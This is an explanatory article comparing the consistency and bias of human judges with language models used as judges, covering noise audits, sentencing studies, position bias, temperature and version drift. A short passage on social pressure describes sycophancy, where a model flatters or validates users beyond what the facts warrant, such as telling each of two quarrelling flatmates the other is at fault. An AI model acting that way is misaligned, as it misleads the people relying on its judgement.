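# How consistent and how independent are language models' judgements compared with people's?

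## Noise, bias and social pressure in human and machine judgement

A judgement is an assessment of a case for which no rule fixes the answer, such as a grade for an essay, a premium for an unusual risk or a prison term for a bank robber. Psychologists and statisticians have long measured how far people agree in their judgements. In the past few years, schools, companies and researchers have handed some of these judgements to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to prompts. A model that scores, ranks or decides on material it is given is called an LLM judge.

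People who favour machine judgement often argue that it is more consistent than human judgement. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2022) wrote that algorithms "eliminate noise", meaning unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, but can perpetuate discrimination. He was discussing programs that rely on statistical predictors, and language models work differently. Whether his claim applies to them depends on how noise adds to error and where it can enter a model's answer.

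### The two parts of error

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use target shooting to explain the difference between bias and noise. Five friends each fire one shot from the same rifle. The team is biased if the shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter widely around it. From the back of the target, the scatter is still visible but the bull's-eye is not, so nobody can tell how far off the shots were. Researchers can therefore measure noise without knowing the right answer, but they need the right answer to measure bias. This is one reason why studies of consistency are much easier to run than studies of accuracy.

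The two parts combine in a simple formula. Take each judgement's distance from the right answer, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, and

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. The proof takes one line. Each error equals the bias plus that judgement's deviation from the average judgement. Squaring the sum gives bias², the deviation squared, and a cross term, and the cross terms add up to zero because deviations from an average always do.

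Suppose the right answer is 10. Five people answer 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. A model, asked five times, answers 13 every time.

| | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error | Error of the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| One model, five runs | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The model is the worse judge even though it is perfectly steady. Averaging helps only the people, since the mean of the model's five 13s is still 13. The people's average has zero error only because the example uses tidy numbers. For five new people from a similar crowd, with independent errors, the expected squared error of their average would be 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, still far below the model's 9.

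If the model's bias in this example were 2, its squared error would be 4, which is lower than a typical single person's but higher than that of the panel of five. Consistency therefore helps when the bias is small, and the comparison depends on whether the alternative is one person or several.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that he suspected noise was a larger source of error than bias in many situations. He thought bias gets more attention because people can recognise it in a single decision and tell a causal story about it, while noise shows up only in statistics.

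In *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, an interview with Cowen (2018), Kahneman said that averaging judgements works when their errors are independent. He gave the example of Google, which has at least four people assess each job candidate separately. Averaging four independent assessments halves the standard deviation of the error, which falls with the square root of the number of assessments. If the assessors share a mistake, averaging doesn't remove it and makes everyone more confident of it.

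### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Sentences vary between judges for several reasons. In *Noise*, a summary of the book for a general audience, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish these reasons using the example of two judges in one courthouse. Suppose, for illustration, that Judge A sentences a burglar to six years in prison and a fraudster to four, while Judge B, given the same two files, sentences the burglar to two years and the fraudster to four.

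Judge A's sentences average five years and Judge B's average three. This difference in overall harshness is level noise. A also thinks the burglar deserves a longer sentence than the fraudster, while B thinks the reverse. This disagreement about how cases compare is pattern noise. If A first gave the burglar six years, then reread the file on a worse day and gave seven, the extra year would be occasion noise, the variation in one judge's decisions from one time to the next.

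When the three are independent their squares add up, as bias and noise do:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Whether a study can distinguish level, pattern and occasion noise depends on its design. Measuring level noise requires several judges on the same cases, and measuring pattern noise requires several cases as well. Measuring occasion noise requires the same judge to see the same case twice. Studies of people often omit this because professionals are busy and tend to remember what they said.

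### What noise audits found among people

Kahneman became interested in the subject through a study at an insurance company. He told Cowen that the company wrote realistic cases of a routine but expensive kind, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 underwriters put a dollar figure on each one. Disagreement was measured as the difference between the figures of two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by their average. For example, if the figures were $7,250 and $12,750, the difference would be $5,500 and the average $10,000, giving 55%.

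The audit found a gap of about that size. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book, gives a median difference of 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. When 828 senior executives in various industries were asked how much variation they would expect, their median answer was 10%. Kahneman gave slightly different figures in 2018, 50% for underwriters and 58% for claims, so the exact percentages are best treated as approximate. In both sets, the differences were more than four times the executives' median estimate.

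Kahneman and his co-authors call an exercise like this a noise audit. It measures how much judgements vary without comparing them with a correct answer, so we can't tell from the 55% figure what the right premium was or whether the company charged too much on average. The reported figure also combines the three kinds of noise.

In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked 50 federal trial judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont to sentence the same defendants on paper. Over six weeks they sent the judges 30 real presentence reports with the names and places altered. Twenty of the reports represented the courts' ordinary cases. In one of these, an extortion case, the sentences ran from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all, and in 12 they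 still disagreed after the researchers set aside the most extreme sentences at each end.

Partridge and Eldridge found that nearly all the judges were more severe than their colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others. The few who were consistently severe or consistently lenient accounted for only a minor part of the disagreement. More experienced judges did not agree with each other any more closely.

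Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, put numbers on the split. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges in their chambers and asked each of them to sentence 16 hypothetical offenders. Every case gave seven facts, among them the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and record, and the money involved, and the researchers balanced the facts across the cases so that they could separate the effects. For 208 judges they then divided up the variance in prison time:

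- 45% came from the case, which is the part that ought to matter.
- 21% came from judges being harsher or milder overall, which is level noise.
- 34% came from interactions, mostly between the judge and particular facts of the case. That is largely pattern noise.

The biggest of those interactions concerned the crime itself, as judges disagreed about how bad fraud is compared with robbery. However, each source's share of the variance depended on the type of penalty. For time under supervision after or instead of prison, the case accounted for 1% of the variance and the judge's general tendency for 55%.

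The average prison term in the survey was seven years. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study with the same average in which two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

Both studies have a weakness, which is that judges sentenced defendants only on paper. A judge may be careless when nobody goes to prison, and Partridge and Eldridge conceded that this could exaggerate the disagreement. They noted that their method could also understate it, because in a real court different probation officers would have written different reports on similar offenders. Records of real sentences avoid these problems, but the judges sentenced different defendants, which makes their decisions harder to compare. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by TRAC, a group that analyses federal records, covers 873 judges and 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In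 half of the 159 courthouses compared, TRAC found that judges' median sentences differed by 16 months or more.

No judge sentenced the same file twice in either sentencing experiment, so the other figures include any occasion noise, which cannot be measured separately. Kahneman and colleagues report evidence of occasion noise among software developers, whose estimates of the time needed for the same task differed by 71% on average when made on two separate days.

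### How a language model produces a judgement

A language model's output can change at several steps, and each introduces a different kind of noise. Sibony and Sunstein write that "Algorithms are noise-free, unlike humans," because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. That is true of a fixed formula, which lacks these steps.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Asked for a score, it computes a number for every token that could come next and turns those numbers into probabilities:

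p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z(j) / T) over all tokens j

Here z(i) is the model's raw number for token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

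If a model at temperature 1 gives an essay a 6 with probability 20%, a 7 with 50% and an 8 with 30%, repeated runs will scatter around a mean of 7.1. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the model gives a 7 every time. If the essay deserves an 8, the fixed 7 has a squared error of 1, which is better than the expected 1.3 for a single draw at temperature 1 but worse than the roughly 0.81 for the average of many draws. Setting the temperature to zero removes the scatter, but it also discards the information that the model gave some weight to an 8.

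Sampling is thus a source of occasion noise, and it can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models scored answers to 29 questions over 50 trials. Re-running the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between questions accounted for the other 55.3%. These shares depend on the material as well as the judge, and the same noise would make up a smaller share if the answers varied more in quality. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of 1.2 points, while the competing answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average.

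Noise can also enter through the prompt. With greedy decoding, a model repeats its answer only if the text stays the same, and people rarely write the same thing twice. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports tests in which researchers made small surface changes to the text a model judged, such as adding filler words common on social media. The model had to choose one of two options or neither. With informal fillers added at a realistic rate, Llama, run with random sampling off, changed about 12% of its verdicts, and GPT changed about 2%. If an organisation's wording varies from day to day, this effect will appear as occasion noise. If each department keeps its own prompt, the departments will behave like separate judges, with their own levels and patterns.

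Different models should be treated as different judges, and so should different versions of one model, because an update can change the judgements even if the model's name stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports on 12 LLM judges scoring public collections of student essays. On one collection, their severity spread over 15–33% of the score range, while the two trained people who had marked each set differed by 0.7–1.0%. Part of this gap comes from the number of judges. The most and least severe of twelve judges will lie further apart than two judges picked at random, roughly three times as far if severity follows a bell curve. Dividing the models' spread by three still leaves 5% or more of the score range. The models' severity also varied with the quality of the essay, so a constant correction would not remove the differences.

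Language models used as judges can differ from one another more than a single model varies between runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judge models scoring the same outputs differed from one another two to four times as much as one judge varied over ten runs. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), collecting more test items reduces the error that comes from the items, but reducing the error from judges' disagreement about the systems under test requires more judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that stronger models gave more uniform answers from run to run, while the fixed offsets between the models judging them remained substantial.

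That last result concerns the models that wrote the answers, whose variation is easy to confuse with the judge's. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separates the two by collecting each model's answers three times and scoring every set three times. Scores varied about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much across new sets of answers as across repeated scorings of the same set. Re-running the whole process and attributing all the variation to the judge would therefore make the judge look much less consistent than it is.

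After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human ratings. People compare or score its answers, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. A preference that most raters share becomes a bias in every copy of the model, so repeat runs won't reveal it. A preference for agreement may be one such bias, and researchers have studied it as a possible cause of flattery in models. Models from different companies may also share some errors.

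The word "steadier" is therefore ambiguous. An insurer that replaces 50 underwriters with one model and one fixed prompt eliminates level and pattern noise because it now has a single judge. Giving all the work to one underwriter would have done the same, if one person could have handled it. To learn whether models are steadier judges than people, one has to compare a model's repeat runs with a person's repeat judgements, and a panel of models with a panel of people.

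### Measuring agreement and pressure

Test-retest reliability, the usual measure of a single judge's consistency, is how closely a second set of scores for the same items matches the first. It is often expressed as a correlation. People need a gap of days or weeks between rounds, or they will remember their answers and seem more consistent than they are. A model can be retested immediately, because in a fresh conversation it normally has no record of the earlier run. A plain correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores, so it is still perfect if every score drops by two points in the second round.

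For verdicts such as pass or fail, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement between two judges after removing the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two examiners each pass 90 of 100 essays and agree on 84. Two people passing essays at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.11. If each examiner had passed half the essays, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. A raw agreement figure therefore means little without the pass rate. Like reliability, kappa does not measure accuracy, since two judges who make the same mistakes will score 1.

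Social pressure requires different measures, because the case stays the same while the people around it change. Conformity is changing an answer towards that of a group. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user beyond what the facts or the case warrant. Researchers call it social sycophancy when it affirms the user's actions or self-image, which can happen without any false statements. A status cue is information about a person's rank, fame or institution that is irrelevant to the quality being judged, such as a famous name on a weak paper.

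Social pressure can cause either component of error, bias or noise. If nearly every user wants to hear that their essay is good, a judge that gives in to them will score essays too high on average, which is bias. Pressure causes noise when it pushes the judge towards different verdicts on the same case, as when two flatmates each describe the same quarrel to a chatbot and each hears that the other is at fault. Such a model might still easily pass a test-retest check if the tester always gave the same flatmate's account.

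Changing one's mind is often reasonable, because a group may know something and a user who objects may be right. An experiment on social pressure therefore has to use a group that is wrong or an irrelevant cue. It also needs a control condition without the pressure, since otherwise occasion noise will look like yielding to pressure.

### The human side of the comparison

A claim that a model judges better than people needs a human baseline, which is how people do on the same task. The baseline is matched if those people saw the same material as the model, and borrowed if the figure comes from other studies. The trained markers in *LLM Judges as Raters* are close to a matched baseline, since they had scored the same sets of essays as the models. The 55% from the insurance audit would be a borrowed baseline for a model's essay scores, and a poor one, because the tasks are unrelated and one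 figure is a share of a marking scale while the other is a gap between dollar amounts.

The range of human results makes it even riskier to borrow a human baseline. Trained markers using a common scale differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while federal judges could not agree on whether a defendant should go to prison. Someone could therefore make the same model look consistent by comparing it with the judges, or inconsistent by comparing it with the markers. Even a matched baseline can mislead if the people were hurried volunteers and experts normally do the job.

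To test the claim that language models are steadier than people, researchers need to have both judge the same cases repeatedly, measure the three kinds of noise separately and check for bias. Testing the claim that models are less swayed by groups, by rank or by the person asking means putting people and models under the same pressure and counting how often each gives way when it should not.

The last claim is that models do not tire. Sibony and Sunstein count tiredness and bad moods among the causes of occasion noise in human judges, and a model has no body to wear out. But when a model works through a long batch of cases in one conversation, the earlier cases stay in its input and could alter its later verdicts even without fatigue. Researchers could test this in both people and models by placing the same case early in the batch for some judges and late for others.

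## Repeated scoring of the same item

Giving a judge the same case twice is the most direct test of its consistency, and it costs little with a language model. Researchers have now done this on a large scale, sometimes changing nothing between runs and sometimes changing the order of the options, the wording or the version of the model. Most of these studies did not also ask people to repeat the task, so they show how consistent models are but rarely whether people are less so. They also treated each item separately, so they did not measure drift within one long conversation.

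### The same pair in two orders

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026 from 21 models made by nine companies, all at temperature zero. For each judgement, a model read two answers to a question and picked the better one. One set of pairs, MT-Bench, comes with verdicts from human experts. Another, JudgeBench, has harder items, many of them in mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. For 16 of the models, the researchers repeated every comparison three to five times and showed each pair in both orders.

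The repeat runs agreed closely, with an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues used the reversed pairs to measure position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Every answer appears equally often in first and second place, so a judge that ignores position should choose the first answer half the time. They defined the bias as the distance between the win rate of answers shown first and 50%.

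| Judge | Test-retest reliability (MT-Bench) | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Kappa with the correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge in the study and had the largest position bias. Both are possible because a retest keeps the answers in the same order, so an error caused by the order recurs. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. In 62 pairs it picks the same answer either way, and in the other 38, where the answers are close, it always picks the one shown first. The answer shown first then wins 62 + 76 = 138 of the 200 comparisons, or 69%, which is a position bias of 0.19. If the judge makes the same choices the next day, its test-retest reliability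 is perfect despite this bias.

Position bias varied a lot, even between models from one company. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none (0.002), while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.125. Newer models were not always less biased. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, compared with 0.045 for the much older GPT-4o. However, Norman and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 and several other models normally do before answering, so the results might differ with reasoning on.

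Many of the judges were less consistent on harder items. The median share of verdicts that changed when the order was reversed rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

In the same study, Norman and colleagues warn against relying on raw agreement with people. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first, second or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and the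 kappa apparently includes them.

More recent models still sometimes change their verdicts when the order of the items changes. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, built a system that writes research proposals and used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare its proposals with those of three other systems. In each of two versions of the experiment, each judge compared 600 pairs in both orders on five criteria. Depending on the criterion, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in 83–92% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72–88%. The two differed most on clarity, where Sol kept about 92% of its verdicts and Opus about 75%.

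These figures don't separate position bias from variation between runs. Ma and colleagues ran each order once, so some verdicts might have changed even if the order had stayed the same. They would have needed repeat runs in the same order as a control.

### How many runs a stable verdict takes

*The Coin Flip Judge?* has many more repeats per item, but it covers only 29 questions and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each question, each model compared the same two answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on that question, which the paper's summary table reports as "86% self-agreement". This was a hard test because the answers were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

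The average combines two quite different groups of questions. On 14 questions, 2.9% of the judges' verdicts differed from the most common verdict, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. The rate reached 56% on one reasoning question, which is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict.

The study tested how many runs are enough by drawing random subsets of the 50 verdicts and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough to reach 90%, but reaching 95% took 11. The 15 harder questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs did not reliably reach 95%.

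Hard questions are the reason 11 runs are needed. If every question had the same 14% chance of a minority verdict on each run, and only two verdicts were possible, the majority of three runs would match the judge's usual verdict about 95% of the time (0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14). If the minority chance is 45%, the majority of 11 runs matches it only about 63% of the time. An organisation can therefore save money by running every case a few times and repeating only those with divided verdicts. Even when the majority matches the judge's usual verdict, that verdict may be wrong.

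The judges also disagreed with each other. Their majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). With so few questions, the margin of error on that figure is about 15 percentage points.

### What a fair comparison with people needs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* compares its 86% with two figures for people from earlier work, 81% agreement on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors vote between two models' answers), and calls the models' consistency comparable to people's. But the 86% measures a model's agreement with itself, which only occasion noise affects. The human figures measure agreement between different people, which level and pattern noise also affect. People should therefore look less consistent in this comparison even if each person always gives the same answer.

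The two numbers are also calculated differently. The 86% measures how often a run matches the majority of 50 runs, whereas agreement between people usually measures how often two individual verdicts match. If a judge gives its minority verdict 14% of the time, two of its runs agree in only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of cases. The study also found 76% agreement between two models, which is more comparable to the human figures, but the people judged different items, and the paper acknowledges that no human raters judged its own items.

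A fair test would have several people and several models judge the same items twice and use the same statistic for both groups. Such data are scarce. Haldar and Hockenmaier note in *Rating Roulette* (2025) that existing benchmarks for judging machine-written text contain no data on how well human annotators agree with themselves, although researchers in essay grading and clinical diagnosis routinely report it.

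Their own experiments show that a model's self-agreement can be poor. They ran three openly available models three times on each item and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and can handle more than two sets of ratings. When the models checked summaries for factual errors, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen 3 32B. On MT-Bench it was lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively. Norman and colleagues found average reliability of 0.94 on the same benchmark, but they used temperature zero and mostly different models. A figure for how consistent language models are is of little use without the temperature.

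Ma and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison, although only for agreement between judges. Two researchers in the field ranked proposals on ten of the topics, using the same criteria as the models. The two people gave exactly the same verdict in 44% of comparisons, and the two models did so in 82%. Much of that difference comes from ties. One person declared a tie in 30–83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while no other judge, human or model, did so in more than 17%. The people preferred opposite proposals in 10% of comparisons and the models in about 7%, which is not a clear difference with only two people and ten topics. The models may also agree partly because they share errors.

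### Variation at temperature zero

Language models often give different outputs for identical input even with greedy decoding, which should be deterministic. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still split its verdicts evenly on one question. Some of this variation may be position bias, since the main experiment shuffled the order of the answers between runs. If the temperature 0 runs did too, a judge that always picked the first answer would produce an even split even if it were deterministic.

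*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) avoided that problem by asking for scores on single answers. Five models scored real questions and answers from a company's chatbot ten times each, at temperature 0 and at 1, on relevance, accuracy and completeness. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores varied little or not at all. The two GPT models' scores were steadier than at 1 but still varied, and the two Claude models' were barely steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more at 0 than at 1.

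The usual explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits. If we keep only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when we add from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If we add the two 0.4s first, we get 101. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions inside the model. The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model outputs. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token, so a justification that starts differently may end in a different score.

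This fits the pattern of stable easy cases and unstable close ones, but neither *The Coin Flip Judge?* nor Lau tested the cause directly. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Ma and colleagues used to write proposals, does not accept a custom one.

Switching sampling off can also slightly reduce accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier had the same models check summaries using a single run with sampling, the majority of three such runs, and a run with sampling off. Llama's accuracy, averaged over good and bad summaries, was 59.1%, 61.4% and 58.4%, in that order, and Qwen's was 79.4%, 80.6% and 79.2%. The majority of three was the most accurate for all three models, but by only one to three percentage points.

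### Severity and halo in essay scoring

The most thorough repeated-scoring study is *LLM Judges as Raters*, which borrows its methods from research on human examiners. Its author pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The study used 2,377 student essays, of which 977 were in Portuguese, written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 were in English, from an American collection. Twelve models from four companies each scored every Brazilian essay three times, and eleven of them also scored the English essays. The study took about 110,000 requests and cost roughly $460.

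Severity is a marker's overall tendency to score higher or lower than a reference, and differences in severity between markers are called level noise. On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. The choice of model could therefore change a student's score by about a fifth of the scale.

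Two trained people had marked every English essay. Because there were more models than markers, the study also compared standard deviations, and the models' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the markers'. That ratio is rough, since a standard deviation estimated from two people is very imprecise, but it was large on all four sets of essays. The markers had also been trained to a common standard, while the models had only a written scoring guide. Untrained people might have differed much more than these markers did.

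Correlation with human scores did not reveal any of this, because uniform shifts don't affect it. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. These values are low partly because of the human scores, which came from online correction services with no record of who marked which essay. On the English essays, the best models correlated with one trained marker at 0.51–0.69, depending on the set, while the two trained markers correlated with each other at 0.62–0.77.

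The repeat runs make it possible to split the variance of the Brazilian scores much as Clancy and colleagues did for prison sentences, this time with occasion noise as a separate item:

- 60% came from the essays and the topics set, which is the part that ought to matter.
- 17% came from differences in the models' severity (level noise).
- 15% came from models ranking essays or topics differently (pattern noise).
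- 8% came from repeat runs of the same model on the same essay (occasion noise).

The case accounted for a smaller share in the sentencing survey, but the two tasks are too different to show that models judge better than federal judges. Variation among one model's repeated scores of the same item was the smallest part of the noise, at 8%. An organisation that tests one model and finds its scores repeatable still hasn't measured the other 32%.

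The consequences are clearest at a pass mark. For one set of English essays, the study took one trained marker's scores as the standard and set the pass mark at 4 out of 6. Essays that this marker passed but another trained marker failed made up 4% of the total. The models did far worse against the same standard, with shares ranging from 11% to 86% and a median of 66%.

A second fault that examiners look for is halo, where a marker's overall impression affects scores for separate qualities. A marker who loves an essay's argument may also overrate its grammar. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so similar sub-scores are not enough to show halo. The study therefore fitted a statistical model that predicted each sub-score from the essay's quality, the marker's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. It then measured how strongly the differences between actual and predicted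 sub-scores were correlated. If a marker's scores for argument and grammar are both higher than predicted on the same essays, that suggests halo.

The models showed less halo than the human markers when both scored the same English essays on the same criteria. On one set of essays, the models' median halo was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. On the other it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo than the person with the higher figure. The author ran this comparison after the planned one, which had suggested slightly more halo in the models than in trained people. The planned comparison had used different essays and criteria for each group, with the models marking Portuguese essays and the people marking English ones.

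There is thus no credible evidence that models have a larger halo effect than trained markers. The claim that they have a smaller one is not secure either, because the second comparison was not pre-registered and the measure depends on how it is calculated. The same human markers had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 on this measure when the calculation left the models out.

### Rewording, typos and irrelevant sentences

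Rewording a judge's instructions is a test partway between repeating a run and giving the judge a new case. *The Coin Flip Judge?* gave its judges two sets of instructions with the same meaning, one starting "You are an impartial judge" and the other asking for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and step-by-step work. With two judges and ten questions, the majority verdict differed between the two versions in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain all of these changes, though it could explain some where the runs were almost evenly split.

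In the essay study, rewording the scoring guide in Portuguese left the order of the models from lenient to harsh almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.89), but in English the order shifted considerably (0.56). One model may therefore be harsher than another only under a particular prompt.

Typing errors in a text can also change a model's verdict on it. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, four language models judged whether each of 3,822 passages supported one of two people in a stereotyped question, such as who lacked stamina, or neither. When about 30% of the words were given typing errors, Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7% of its verdicts, Qwen 3 8B 4.0%, GPT-5.4 1.7% and Google's Gemma 4 12B 1.2%. Adding informal spelling and missing punctuation as well raised Llama's figure to 12.3% and Gemma's to 1.8%. The three smaller models ran with sampling off, so the typos caused their changes. Gemma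 changed fewer verdicts than GPT-5.4 despite being much smaller, so a large commercial model isn't always the most consistent choice.

Judges were much more likely to switch from "neither" to one of the two people than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. This error is mainly bias, so averaging over many badly typed posts would not remove it. The researchers suggest that a judge needs the whole passage to see that it is neutral, while a single surviving fragment can suggest a stereotype. The study had no human readers, who might also misread text with errors in a third of its words.

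Some American judges have begun to ask chatbots what ordinary people mean by a word, which gives legal scholars a practical interest in wording. Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court did so in a case that depended on whether an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. Carissa Chen tested this idea by putting 100 historical questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries, according to Harvard Law School's report of a panel discussion. The answers changed over time and when she added irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable.

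Chen argued that a person would probably give the same answer about the tomato in six months' time. That is plausible for tomatoes, but the report gives no human data. People change their minds on harder questions, as the software developers did with their time estimates. A company may also have updated its model between Chen's queries, which could explain some of the changes over time.

A related study, *Not ready for the bench* (2025), compared models' judgements of ordinary meaning with those of native speakers and tested whether the models' judgements changed when the question was rephrased. It concluded that they are unstable and do not match people's. The instability is a particular problem in court, because a lawyer could try several phrasings and present only the answer that helped.

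### What repeats, swaps and fixed versions repair

Running a judge several times and averaging the scores reduces occasion noise and nothing else. With k independent runs, the squared error of the average is

bias² + occasion noise² ÷ k

where bias is the judge's own average error on that item. In the essay study, the variance between repeat runs averaged 1,877 squared points across the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average offset of 189 points contributes 189² = 35,721. Even unlimited repeats would therefore have removed only about 5% of the two combined.

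Repeated scoring added even less with the small model judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each scored 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Nine people scored the same answers, and their average scores correlated at only 0.275 with Llama's and 0.340 with Qwen's. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, which is unusually high for ratings of this kind. Tiwari's models were small and dated, and the answers came from a very weak model, so these results provide little evidence about current systems.

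Researchers can deal with position bias in pairwise comparisons by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped. Let d be how strongly the judge prefers answer X to answer Y on their content, and p the advantage it gives to whichever comes first. The judge picks X if d + p is above zero when X comes first, and if d − p is above zero when X comes second. If d is larger than p in size, the verdict is the same both times. If p is larger, the verdicts contradict each other and researchers usually record a tie. This stops an answer from winning because of its position, but researchers still can't tell which answer the judge would have preferred without the position effect.

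Swapping the order of two answers also doesn't remove a preference for something in the answers themselves. For instance, GPT-4o-mini had written one of the two answers in every pair in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, and if it favours its own style, it will do so in either order. Swapping also can't be used when an essay is scored on its own.

Fixing the version protects against a different problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared older and newer versions of several models on the same Brazilian essays:

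| Change of version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen its average fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. The school could avoid this by keeping the old version, but only while the company offered it. During the study, the provider cut off the author's access to Claude Sonnet 4, so only eleven models scored the English essays. Some model names on commercial platforms do not refer to a fixed version.

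One safeguard is to rescore the same set of essays at regular intervals. In the study's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while detecting the smallest change took about 100. Rescoring can show that a judge has changed, but a fixed version keeps whatever harshness or leniency it started with.

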